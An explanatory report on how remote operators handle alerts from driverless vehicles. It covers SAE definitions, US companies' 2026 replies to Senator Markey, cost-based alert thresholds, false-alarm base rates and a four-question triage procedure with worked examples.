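# How remote operators decide what to do when an automated vehicle sends an alert

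## What remote operators do when a driverless vehicle asks for help

Remote operators help driverless vehicles from a distance. The vehicles drive themselves almost all of the time, but occasionally one meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as cones that might close either of two lanes. An operator in a control centre then receives an alert and decides what, if anything, to do. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked robotaxi and driverless-truck companies for details of this work, and seven replied. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the role at the truck company Aurora to that of a dispatcher, who gives a driver information but does not drive.

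### One request, from stopping to moving again

Motional's reply to Markey contains a compact example from passenger service. A vehicle in a low-speed pickup area meets traffic controls of an unusual kind. It stops. It then sends the remote centre a request, along with information about the scene and a plan of its own for getting through. The agent on duty can approve the plan or suggest another path. Motional's instance is two lane changes in a row, which take the vehicle into the outer lane and past the blockage, so that it need not wait for the traffic to clear. The answer goes back to the vehicle, and the software checks the surroundings again at the moment of moving. If there is an object in the path, the vehicle stays where it is, whatever the agent suggested. If the path is clear, it changes lanes and the trip goes on. (Motional offered this as an illustration, not as the record of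 a particular trip.)

The vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that stopped it and later changed lanes. The ADS's moment-to-moment work is called the dynamic driving task, a term most of the field defines using J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. According to *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021), the task covers detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, controlling speed and steering, and making the vehicle conspicuous with its lights. It does not include choosing the destination.

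Unless an automated driving system can drive anywhere, it has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers intend it to work in. A vehicle can need help while it is still inside its ODD. For example, a pickup area on a permitted street in fine weather might have a sign that the software cannot interpret.

When a vehicle leaves its ODD or part of the system fails, a level 4 ADS on SAE's scale, the kind robotaxis use, has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. SAE describes this as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash. Parr, Harvey and colleagues, human-factors researchers who compared types of remote operation in 2024, note that the standard also allows a moving minimal risk condition when a full stop would put people in more danger. They add that stopping also gives the operator time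 to find out what has happened. If Motional's agent and vehicle cannot resolve the problem together, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send staff to it.

### Who watches, who decides and who steers

Remote work on driverless vehicles comes in three main kinds.

| | Who watches the road | Who decides what to do | Who steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | The ADS, while a person also watches one or more vehicles for signs of trouble | The ADS, unless the person finds a reason to step in | The ADS |
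| Remote assistance | The ADS, while a person studies the scene in order to answer | The person advises or approves; the ADS accepts or refuses | The ADS |
| Remote driving | The remote driver | The remote driver | The remote driver, for whatever part of the task they have taken over |

J3016 defines remote assistance as "event-driven" information or advice given to an ADS that has met a situation it cannot manage. It defines remote driving as performing some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. With remote assistance, the ADS keeps driving, so the person helping does not have to answer in real time. Bogdoll and colleagues conclude that a vehicle receiving assistance stays at level 4, while one that needs a remote driver drops to level 1 or 2, roughly the status of a private car with driver-support features.

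Other authors use the same terms differently, so it helps to check a study's definitions first. Parr and colleagues use four categories, in which "remote assistance" means helping passengers, emergency services or recovery crews. Most of what SAE calls remote assistance falls under their "remote management" category.

People argue about the "decides" column. If Motional's agent thinks of the two lane changes, the agent has planned a manoeuvre, which J3016 lists as part of driving. Identifying objects raises the same problem. A remote person might identify a strange shape in the road, but doing so is part of the driving task, so on a strict reading an assistant could not pass the answer on to the ADS. Bogdoll and colleagues counted such systems as assistance anyway and admitted that the classification was unclear.

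*Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, lists jobs that an assistant might do: interpreting a traffic signal or a hand gesture, judging whether a shape is a person, allowing a vehicle into the opposing lane to pass an obstruction, and judging whether it may move after a crash. He considers these life-and-death driving decisions, and thinks the test should be whether the operator's decision can hurt someone, regardless of whether the operator has a steering wheel. The companies reply that the automated driving system checks every suggestion and rejects unsafe ones.

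A January 2024 incident supports Koopman's argument. A Waymo robotaxi went through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid. No injuries were reported. The incident shows that the refusal mechanism is likely to be weakest when the ADS has asked for help with something it could not make out. The ADS can detect a cyclist in a suggested path, but in these cases it has much less to check the operator's answer against.

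### What US companies reported in early 2026

All seven companies that replied to Markey described remote assistance, and only Tesla said that its operators may also drive.

Aurora's remote specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. Nuro's assistants give "limited, structured input". May Mobility's agents suggest driving choices that fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, or approve such choices when the vehicle proposes them. Zoox's tacticians assess a scene or suggest a path. Waymo's agents have tasks that range from checking whether a cabin is clean to proposing a way round an obstacle.

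Tesla's operators can give advice, change the vehicle's path, and send a few direct commands, including a short, slow nudge forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, they may take direct control. The vehicle must be at a standstill when they take over, and the system limits its speed to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that operators can get a vehicle out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it on foot.

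Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a vehicle is stuck partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is on the shoulder. Nobody had used the tool outside training when Waymo wrote in February 2026. It is debatable whether an agent who starts a short movement at a chosen steering angle is advising the vehicle or driving it. J3016's phrase "part or all" of the driving task, if anything, favors calling it driving.

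The companies wrote these accounts themselves, for a senator who had voiced concern. Only Waymo cited an outside check on this point. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, including whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

### Alerts, requests and three ways a response can turn out

An alert is any signal that something may need an operator's attention, such as a call for help from a Tesla passenger whose door will not open. A request is an alert in which the ADS asks for an answer, an approval or a suggestion. In the standard example, from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a vehicle approaches a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones and asks an agent which lane the cones are meant to close.

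Psychologists who study detection have names for what happens next. Suppose a lorry has broken down in front of a robotaxi and the operator suggests a way round it. That is a hit, since the vehicle needed help and got it. If the operator takes the lorry for one queueing at a light and leaves the robotaxi behind it, that is a miss. Now suppose the robotaxi is behind a bus that is letting passengers off and will pull away in ten seconds, and the operator sends it out into the next lane. That is a false alarm. In ordinary speech a false alarm is a signal with nothing behind it, but here the term describes the operator's response. (Leaving the robotaxi behind the bus would have been right, and researchers call that a correct rejection.)

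Real responses are hard to sort into these categories. Waymo told Markey that its automated driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered. If the bus leaves while the agent is still looking at it, it is unclear whether the vehicle needed help. Somebody has to choose how long a vehicle can wait before it counts as needing help, and the number of misses and false alarms will depend on that choice.

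### Answering requests and supervising a fleet

Operators with the same job title can have quite different jobs. In event-driven work, an operator sees a vehicle only after it sends a request. A Waymo agent waits in a pool, receives a request from a vehicle he or she may never have seen before, answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests. Software assigns the operators to vehicles, and they cannot connect to one at will. In continuous supervision, a person watches several vehicles for a whole shift and has to notice when one is in trouble.

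In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo rejects a comparison some people had made between its agents and aircraft dispatchers, saying that dispatchers, unlike its agents, actively follow a flight from beginning to end. Zoox says its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but that a tactician becomes involved only when a request arrives.

Much of the research on remote operators is about continuous supervision, but most US robotaxi companies say their operators respond to events as they arise. Results from one kind of work may not apply to the other.

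The largest difference is in how trouble is detected. A supervisor can miss a stuck vehicle because their attention has drifted after a quiet hour, and much human-factors research concerns this kind of lapse. An agent who waits for requests isn't watching the vehicles, so they depend on the ADS to detect that it is in difficulty. If it doesn't, even an alert agent won't know about the problem. A study of how long people take to spot trouble across six video feeds is therefore weak evidence about the failures of an event-driven centre.

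Supervisors and event-driven agents also start with different information. A supervisor may have watched the vehicle approach the roadworks and have some idea of how it got there. An event-driven agent hasn't seen the approach, which is one reason Waymo's agents can rewind the camera feeds. Supervisors also see mostly normal driving, while event-driven agents see mainly requests for help, which may make the agents readier to act than supervisors. This effect is plausible but not established for robotaxi agents, and they could instead become less ready to act at a company where most requests resolve themselves.

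Findings about how people understand a scene through cameras should generalize better than others, because judging distance or predicting what a pedestrian will do is about equally hard whatever led the person to look.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any one time and about 3,000 vehicles. Nobody could usefully watch 40-odd vehicles at once, and Waymo's agents do not try to, because their work is event-driven. The fleet has since grown. A recall that NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, acknowledged in June covered 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation systems. Two recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles each, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes to be the entire fleet. Dividing the November fleet by 70 would not give a current ratio, because the agent count dates from February.

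### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Writers on automation often say that a person is "in the loop" when the system needs their input before it acts, and "on the loop" when they can step in but don't have to. Motional's agent would be in the loop when approving a plan for a stopped vehicle, while a supervisor watching a fleet would be on the loop.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that such phrases hide more than they explain. The title is modelled on "greenwashing", because mentioning a human makes a system sound safe without showing what the human can do. They trace the confusion to two different meanings of "loop". In an information loop, a person learns what is going on but may not be able to change it. In a control loop, the person's instructions change what the machine does.

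Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone, with the losses in decision tasks. They write about AI decision systems in general, so this is weak evidence about robotaxi agents. Part of their criticism also doesn't apply to remote operation. They accept that controlling a remote machine involves a real loop, in which sensor data goes out to a person and instructions come back, and remote assistance works this way.

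A remote operator's instruction may not be binding. Zoox told Markey that its tacticians are not "in the loop" until the automated driving system (ADS) sends a request. The remote team has information about the fleet before then. After the request, the tactician can influence the vehicle, but the ADS makes the final decision about its path. Wilson and colleagues would rather people asked what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect than whether the person is "in the loop". They also ask whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction first. For a vehicle waiting in a pickup area, the answer determines what happens if the agent never responds.

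## When the vehicle should raise an alert

An operator who waits for requests sees nothing until one arrives, so the designers of the automated driving system (ADS) make part of the operator's decision in advance by choosing which conditions raise an alert and what confidence level the software must reach first. If that threshold is too high, vehicles sit stuck in traffic with nobody looking at them, and if it is too low, operators spend time on vehicles that would have continued without help.

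### What sets off an alert

The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a non-binding paper on method, sorts remote interventions by who starts them (the ADS, a passenger or the operator) and why. The cause may be a hazard on the road or in the cabin, a technical failure, or a "functional insufficiency", which roughly means that nothing has broken but the software is not good enough for the situation. In event-driven centres, operators rarely start interventions.

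In practice designers work with a more concrete list.

| Trigger | Example | What the alert rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in perception | The software cannot tell whether a shape in the lane is a bag or a rock | An estimate |
| Blocked path | Double-parked cars fill the lane | An estimate of whether they will move |
| A rule in the way | The only route past a parked lorry crosses a solid line | A check of the plan against traffic rules |
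| Limit of the operational design domain (ODD) | Heavy snow starts on a route the makers approved for light rain | A comparison with fixed limits |
| Fault | Dirt covers a sensor, or a brake light fails | A self-test |
| Collision | Another car hits the vehicle | Impact and motion sensors |
| Passenger's call | A passenger feels ill | A button or intercom |
| A stop that has lasted too long | Cars reach an unsigned junction from every side and all of them wait | A clock |

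Regulations require some alerts. According to the French Ministry for Transportation's summary, the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems requires a vehicle to warn its remote operator, if it has one, when it reaches the edge of its ODD. The vehicle must also report major faults. After a crash, the alert is mostly for bringing in a person, because the vehicle should already be acting. Waymo's collision alerts are meant to reach an agent in about a tenth of a second, but Waymo told Markey that its vehicles pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash.

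A passenger's alert can give the operator a deadline. Draft French rules for urban shuttles describe a stop button that sends a request to the operator. If the shuttle is at a station or just leaving one, it stops immediately. Elsewhere, it stops as soon as it can do so safely, and within 30 seconds, unless the operator acknowledges the request first.

The timer in the last row covers cases that the other triggers miss. Suppose the software mistakes a broken-down lorry for one waiting at a light. Its confidence is high, no part has failed and it has not detected a blocked path, so none of the other triggers raises an alert. A rule that raises an alert after the vehicle has been stationary for, say, two minutes works even when the software's diagnosis is wrong, but it also raises one at every unusually long red light.

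None of these alerts helps in an emergency that unfolds in a second or two. Waymo says its requests are not designed for real-time collision avoidance, which it leaves to the ADS. An alert is useful when the vehicle can wait, or at least keep driving safely, until a person answers.

### What the scenario catalogues contain

Researchers have tried to list the situations in which vehicles will need help. *A Helping Human Hand* (Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues, 2022) describes 74 scenarios for automated public transport. The researchers observed and interviewed control-centre staff, analysed videos of road events and interviewed the safety operators who rode in automated vehicles. Each scenario has a cause, an event and a consequence. In one, the vehicle identifies an object poorly, stops, and waits for the operator to let it proceed. Many scenarios have little to do with driving, such as a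 passenger misusing the intercom, a cigarette setting off the fire alarm, or a bulky suitcase keeping the doors from closing. *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (Tener and Lanir, 2024) presents a set of use cases built from interviews with 14 teleoperation experts.

In *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) consulted thirteen local safety experts, including bus drivers, marshals and event managers. These experts knew the site rather than the technology. The site was the National Exhibition Centre (NEC) in Birmingham, England, where an automated shuttle was due to run. In two sessions of about an hour, the experts described awkward situations on sticky notes, such as "Stag on road", and put the notes on a map of the route.

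The researchers derived 105 scenarios and sorted them by the kind of problem the vehicle would face. Perception problems involve difficulty detecting something, manoeuvre problems concern how to move in response, and decision problems concern the route or overall plan.

| Problem for the vehicle | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Perception only | 7 |
| Manoeuvre only | 4 |
| Decision only | 7 |
| Perception and manoeuvre | 42 |
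| Perception and decision | 15 |
| Manoeuvre and decision | 2 |
| All three | 28 |
| Total | 105 |

The paper reports 14 scenarios with a single problem in its text but 18 in its table. The table is probably right, since 18, 59 and 28 add up to the total of 105 scenarios.

Perception plays a part in 92 of the 105 scenarios but is the only problem in seven, so an alert may need to report more than what the vehicle failed to recognise. In one of the 42 scenarios in the largest group, the vehicle has to recognise a carpet roll lying in the road and then drive around it. If the alert reports only an unidentified object, the operator can identify the carpet, but the vehicle may still be stuck behind it.

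The catalogue also includes a trigger that the vehicle could not detect for itself, which Medojevic and colleagues call "local control". The NEC's control room often reverses traffic flows, closes routes or sends queues through car parks, and it may suspend all transport when a member of the royal family lands at the nearby airport. The control room therefore has to send the alert, but the researchers found no direct link between it and the vehicles.

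The counts are of kinds of situation, regardless of how often each occurs, so a royal visit counts as much as a badly parked car. The scenarios show where the researchers expected a vehicle to struggle, since nobody tested an ADS on them. The experts had just heard a presentation on the weaknesses of automated vehicles, which may have influenced what they remembered. Medojevic and colleagues warn that single sessions may have missed seasonal problems and that an exhibition site is unlike most roads.

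Any such list also ages with the software. In 2022, according to Motional's reply to Markey, about 90% of its remote interactions were about getting past unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional puts down to better lane changing and avoidance. (These are shares of the total, so they do not show how many requests the company's agents handle.)

### How sure the software should be

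There is little doubt about whether a collision has happened or a button has been pressed, but for a strange object or a stationary lorry the software has only a probability. Somebody must choose how high that probability must be before the vehicle raises an alert.

The terms hit, miss and false alarm, which described the operator's response earlier, apply equally to the vehicle's alert. A false alarm is now an alert from a vehicle that did not need help, and a miss is silence from one that did. Let C_false be the cost of the first mistake, C_miss the cost of the second, and p the probability that the vehicle needs help. Raising an alert is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

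(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same derivation for classifiers in general and credits it to Elkan, who published *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* in 2001.

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, perhaps by taking half a minute of an agent's time, and a miss does 19, because a stuck vehicle holds up a street. The vehicle should then send an alert when the probability that it needs help is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. At 10%, silence does 1.9 units of harm on average and an alert does 0.9, so the vehicle should ask for help even though it is 90% likely to be fine, which people sometimes find odd. At 4%, silence does 0.76 units and an alert does 0.96, so the vehicle should not ask.

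A miss can be worse in some places than in others, so the threshold can vary too. If a miss on a fast road is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold there falls to 1%. If a miss in a quiet car park is 4 times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each case can have its own threshold.

The simple version assumes that an alert always fixes the problem. If operators fix it only half the time, an alert saves half the cost of a miss on average, and the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + 9.5), about 9.5%. Doubling the cost of a false alarm has the same effect. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how good the operators are, so the vehicle's data alone are not enough to set it.

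The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that if the software gives a large number of stops a 5% chance of needing help, about one in twenty of those vehicles should turn out to need it. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, explains that calibrated probabilities let a designer change the threshold directly when the costs change, and that poorly calibrated classifiers often perform badly with the standard thresholds. An overconfident ADS would give a 2% chance to stops that actually had a 10% chance, and it would not raise an alert for any of them.

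Putting a number on the harm of a missed hazard is uncomfortable when the miss might injure someone, so some designers set a limit on false alarms instead. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn of hazards a car's cameras cannot see. The system catches as many real hazards as it can while keeping the share of false alarms within a fixed limit. With the limit at 1% of short time windows, it still produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. That figure is very rough, because the hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes and contained about six false alarms. But a rate that looks tiny per window can still mean more false alarms per hour than an operator can tolerate.

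### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if few vehicles need help. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 stopped vehicles need an operator, and the ADS raises an alert for 95% of the vehicles that need help and 10% of those that do not. The operator will get 19 alerts from the 20 vehicles that need help and 98 from the 980 that do not, so about 16% of the 117 alerts will be real.

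This can still be a good system. With the costs used above, sending no alerts for the 1,000 vehicles would cost 380 units, since each of the 20 misses costs 19. Sending an alert at every stop would cost 980. Using the detector costs 117, with 98 units from false alarms and 19 from one miss. (The number of alerts is also 117, but only by coincidence.)

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how often vehicles need help. If the driving software improves until only 5 stops in 1,000 need help, and the detector doesn't change, fewer than 5% of alerts will be real. To keep the alerts worth reading, the company has to reduce false alarms as well as failures. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% in the original example would raise the share of real alerts from 16% to about 66%.

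### What frequent false alarms do to operators

Studies in other fields suggest that false alarms affect how people respond to later alarms. So far we have treated each one as doing the same small harm, as though the operator forgot it at once. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers of safety systems set thresholds low to avoid missing anything, which makes most alarms false. People then trust the alarms less, react more slowly and respond less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

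Computer-security teams and hospitals have false-alert rates not far from the 84% in the example above. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which computer-security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and judged 83% to be false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and the same paper cites evidence that staff respond measurably more slowly to real ones as a result. It also describes security analysts who learn to ignore whole classes of alert that have an innocent local explanation, which it calls rational. An agent who has seen forty requests about the same harmless steam vent would likewise have good reason to skim the next one.

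Experiments with drivers have produced less consistent results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. In the earlier simulator studies it reviews, more false alarms sometimes reduced compliance and sometimes left it about the same. One study even found an advantage to false alarms, because drivers who had stopped relying on the warnings were less affected when the system missed a critical event.

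*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites research that found misses typically reduce trust more than false alarms do. Designers have used this as a reason to prefer systems that flag too much. A pharmacist can quickly dismiss a needless warning about a pill, but a missed error may leave the wrong drug in the bottle.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to remote assistance. Nurses and drivers can ignore an alarm, but a remote agent will normally open a request that the software assigns. The cry-wolf effect may therefore take another form, such as a quick approval after a glance at one camera. That would be harder to detect than an unanswered alarm, and possibly worse, because a careless approval can send the vehicle forward when a slow answer would have left it waiting.

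If false alarms do make agents careless, each one does more harm than taking up half a minute, and the threshold should be higher than the simple calculation gives. Someone could also adjust the threshold while the service is running. The French Ministry for Transportation discusses letting a person outside the vehicle make its alerts more or less selective according to the risk or the operator's mental load, but it regards this as a system update and doubts that operators could do it in real time. Another remedy is to keep the threshold unchanged and rank the alerts once they arrive.

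### Asking before help is needed

SAE's definition of remote assistance applies to situations the ADS cannot manage, but Waymo's vehicles request help sooner. Waymo told Markey that the ADS contacts an agent in ambiguous situations where more context might be useful, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". The company calls this a safety redundancy. These early requests also help explain why the ADS usually resolves the situation itself before an agent answers.

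A vehicle that sends an alert early can keep driving during the several seconds it takes to get an answer. The French ministry estimates that at city speeds of 30 to 50 km/h, ten seconds of warning corresponds to about a hundred metres of road. If a vehicle sends an alert as soon as it detects odd cones a hundred metres ahead, it may have an answer by the time it reaches them. If it sends the alert only after reaching the cones and failing to work out the lane, it will block traffic for the whole wait. If an early alert proves unnecessary because the vehicle can interpret the cones from closer up, it keeps driving.

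An early alert is more likely to be a false one. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* argues that the earlier a driver is warned, the more likely the threat is to disappear before it matters, and that a driver who has seen this happen is less likely to comply next time. Predicting trouble is also harder than recognising it. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested a model that predicts when people will switch off a car's driver assistance. With false alarms limited to about 2% of the time windows without a takeover, the model caught 33% of 308 takeovers, and only 20% at least a second ahead. Those were human drivers with their own reasons for taking over, so the results are weak evidence of how well an ADS can foresee its own difficulties. Still, a designer who wants several seconds of lead time should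 expect more misses or false alarms.

Precautionary requests can worsen congestion when many vehicles send them at once. This happened to Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes requested a confirmation check from an agent before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The slow answers added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. The problem with the alerts was that Waymo had introduced the check "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small and was still using it with a much larger one. Waymo said it would give its vehicles information about regional outages so that they could cross with less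 hesitation.

The backlog also suggests that some of those vehicles were waiting for a reply before moving. A late reply doesn't delay a vehicle that keeps driving after it sends a request, but it does delay one that stops to wait, however confident the software was. Waymo's statement that most requests resolve themselves is consistent with vehicles that keep driving, while the jams in San Francisco look more like the result of vehicles stopping to wait. A company that describes its early requests should state whether the vehicle keeps driving in the meantime.

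Agents who repeatedly study a scene, choose an answer and find that the vehicle has already left may conclude that their answers do not matter much. No published study has shown this in robotaxi agents, but it would be a mild form of the cry-wolf effect, and the few requests that do matter arrive in the same queue as the rest. Some of this risk is avoidable, because a request that the vehicle resolves before an agent opens it can disappear from the queue without taking any attention, while one resolved as an agent is reading it has already taken some. Waymo has not published how many of its requests are of each kind.

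Early requests are therefore worthwhile when the vehicle can keep driving while it waits and the software promptly withdraws requests that are no longer needed, but they are hard to justify when the vehicle will stand in a junction until someone confirms what its software has already determined.

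## Judging how relevant an alert is and what response it needs

The alert threshold determines which alerts an operator sees, but the operator still has to judge how much each one matters and what to do about it. In its non-binding 2024 analysis, the French Ministry for Transportation treats this judgment as separate from deciding what the system reports.

The ministry treats judging the relevance of an alert that has arrived as part of the operator's decision, because the judgement can change the type of action the alert requires. It calls this judgement "closely linked" to remote intervention, the French legal term for an operator's action on an ADS that continues driving. It treats changes to the reporting criteria, such as a cap on alerts per minute or a new ranking for overlapping alerts, as system updates, because they do not give any vehicle a command or an answer.

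A steam vent might trigger forty harmless requests. If engineers then change the software so that the vent no longer raises an alert, they have changed the criteria for raising alerts. If an agent instead opens the forty-first request, recognises the vent and closes the request, the agent has judged its relevance. The agent can still notice if a person is standing in the steam, whereas after the engineers' change no agent would be prompted to check.

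The classification also affects who may sort alerts. French law reserves remote intervention for authorised people, so a company that accepted the ministry's reasoning could hardly let an unauthorised clerk close the unimportant alerts and pass on the rest. The ministry's summary table is less clear than its text. The table's only row on the subject covers real-time changes to the recording of alerts, which the ministry tends to exclude from remote intervention because it thinks them impractical. Someone who read only the table might conclude that the ministry excludes all handling of alerts. The text is the better guide, because the ministry's reason for the exclusion is that nobody can change the criteria in real time, whereas operators routinely judge relevance in real time.

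### What an operator can do about an alert

The ministry's fullest list of responses concerns alerts from passengers. It announces five categories and then lists six:

- instructing the ADS, approving a manoeuvre it proposes, or changing its route or stops
- sending someone to help on board, including police or emergency services
- adjusting a part of the vehicle that is not automated, such as the heating
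- operating an automated function unrelated to driving, such as the doors
- acting on roadside equipment that forms part of the ADS
- acting only to remove doubt or to find out more about the situation

Gathering more information is itself a response to an alert. If a passenger reports smoke, an operator who first looks through the cabin camera is already responding. This can carry a risk, because zooming or turning a camera that the ADS also uses changes what the ADS can detect. The ministry suggests allowing operators to do this only while the vehicle is at a standstill and the ADS is inactive, or giving them a separate set of cameras. If the vehicle has to move to give the operator a better view, for instance by creeping forwards so that they can see round a corner, the ministry counts the instruction to move as remote intervention.

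Some operators cannot resolve certain doubts themselves. Motional told Markey that its agents have no access to cabin cameras or in-car audio, so they would have to rely on someone else to find out whether a passenger had fainted.

Under the draft French rules for urban shuttles, when someone presses the stop button, the shuttle stops within 30 seconds unless the remote operator acknowledges the request, which cancels the stop. In that time the operator has to identify the shuttle, find out why the button was pressed and decide whether stopping there would be worse than going on. If a passenger has fainted and an ambulance is already waiting at the next station, a minute away, the operator might reasonably cancel the stop. If the operator is busy with another vehicle and doesn't respond, the shuttle stops, and an unnecessary stop is usually safer than wrongly going on.

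Waymo's robotaxis have a "Pull over" button, so the rider decides whether to stop and can cancel the request. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator that contains the company's passenger safety plan, Waymo typically answers riders' calls and chats within 60 seconds. If a centre took the full 60 seconds, it would miss the French deadline, and the shuttle would stop before anyone spoke to the passenger.

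### Four questions for sorting alerts

None of the companies that replied to Markey published a full procedure for sorting alerts, and several treated their internal procedures as confidential. The procedure below combines the ministry's categories with the responses the companies describe, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Is anyone in danger?
2. How soon will the situation get worse?
3. Can the ADS resolve it alone?
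4. Does the operator know enough to choose a response?

Danger comes first because it can justify acting before the operator understands everything else. It includes danger to people outside the vehicle, such as a patient in an ambulance that the vehicle is blocking. The second question determines how much time the operator has for the other two. A robotaxi can wait several minutes for an answer in an empty car park, but not with its rear end on a tram track. Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves most of its requests before an agent answers, so an operator who skips the third question will sometimes interfere with a vehicle that was about to move off correctly.

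The answers lead to one of seven responses, or to a combination of them.

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Dismiss | Nobody is in danger, and the cause has gone or never affected the vehicle |
| Wait | The ADS will probably manage alone, and a short delay does little harm |
| Look closer | The operator cannot yet answer one of the questions and has time to find out |
| Confirm a fact | The ADS can plan its own way once it has one piece of information, such as which lane is closed |
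| Approve or suggest a path | The ADS needs permission for its plan, or has no workable plan |
| Order a safe stop | The vehicle is moving, and going on is more dangerous than stopping |
| Send people | Someone may be hurt or under threat, or the vehicle needs help on the spot |

Whether an operator dismisses an alert or waits, the vehicle gets no answer, so the two choices look the same from the street. An operator who waits, however, keeps the alert open and sets a time to check it again. Without a set time, an operator distracted by another request has in effect dismissed the alert.

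Confirming a fact seems to be a smaller intervention than suggesting a path because it leaves the planning to the ADS, but it is not always safer. The ADS can check a suggested path more easily than a fact it could not establish on its own.

Operators will often be unable to answer a question about an alert, and should then choose the action that would do less harm if they were wrong. If a quick check doesn't show whether someone is in danger, they should generally act as though someone is. They should leave the vehicle where it is if they cannot tell whether a path is clear.

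In July 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) described a case in which this kind of caution would matter. Two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo vehicle when the company disabled it and alerted the police. A person watching a cabin camera may be unable to tell a toy gun from a real one, and people on the pavement could be in danger if it is real. If a rider may be committing a crime, Waymo's plan is to end the trip, let the vehicle pull over somewhere safe and call 911. That is a sensible rule when the agent cannot identify a weapon. But it depends on staff being able to watch passengers, which raises the privacy concerns in the article's title, and it can bring armed police to a car with children in it.

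### One van and four different responses

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a white van on a two-way street and sent an alert reporting a blocked path. The alert is the same in all four cases below.

In the first, the van's hazard lights are flashing and its driver is walking up to a house with a parcel. Nobody is in danger and the street is quiet. The driver will probably be back in a minute, and the ADS can then carry on by itself. The operator should wait and check again after a minute or so.

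In the second case, the van's brake lights are on and it hides everything ahead, so the operator can't yet tell whether it is queueing at a traffic light or has broken down. The operator rewinds the camera feed and sees that the van pulled up behind two cars already waiting at a red light. The right response is to confirm that the van is in a queue. Suggesting a way round could have left the robotaxi beside the queue in the oncoming lane.

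In the third case, the van is empty and its driver has carried a ladder and a toolbox into a building. The van could be there all morning. The ADS has planned a path around it, but the path crosses a solid line and needs the operator's approval. If local law allows this for an obstruction and the cameras show that the oncoming lane is empty for a long way, the operator should approve the path. If a bend hides oncoming traffic, the operator should look closer or suggest another route.

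In the fourth case, a man is lying in the road beside the van. The operator should keep the robotaxi where it is, call the emergency services and tell any passenger what is happening. The path round the van may be as clear as in the third case, and the ADS might accept it, but the robotaxi would pass close to an injured person and might get in the way of the ambulance. The company can also keep other vehicles away. Waymo says that when one of its vehicles meets an unplanned road closure, it can quickly route the rest of the fleet around the area.

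A centre that sorted requests only by type would treat all four the same way, but the response each one needs depends on details such as a parcel or a pair of brake lights. If the vehicle's software could interpret those details reliably, it would have been less likely to request help.

### When alerts overlap

Several alerts can have the same cause. A collision might trigger an impact alert, a fault warning, a call from the passenger and, after two minutes, an alert for a long stop. The centre's software should group these, because otherwise four operators may each start handling the same crash.

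The French Ministry for Transportation warns that two people who share the decisions about one vehicle in a dangerous situation may decide inconsistently. It sees less difficulty in assigning two vehicles to two operators. It also thinks a colleague can talk to passengers or the police, since those conversations do not require reactions as fast as a driver's.

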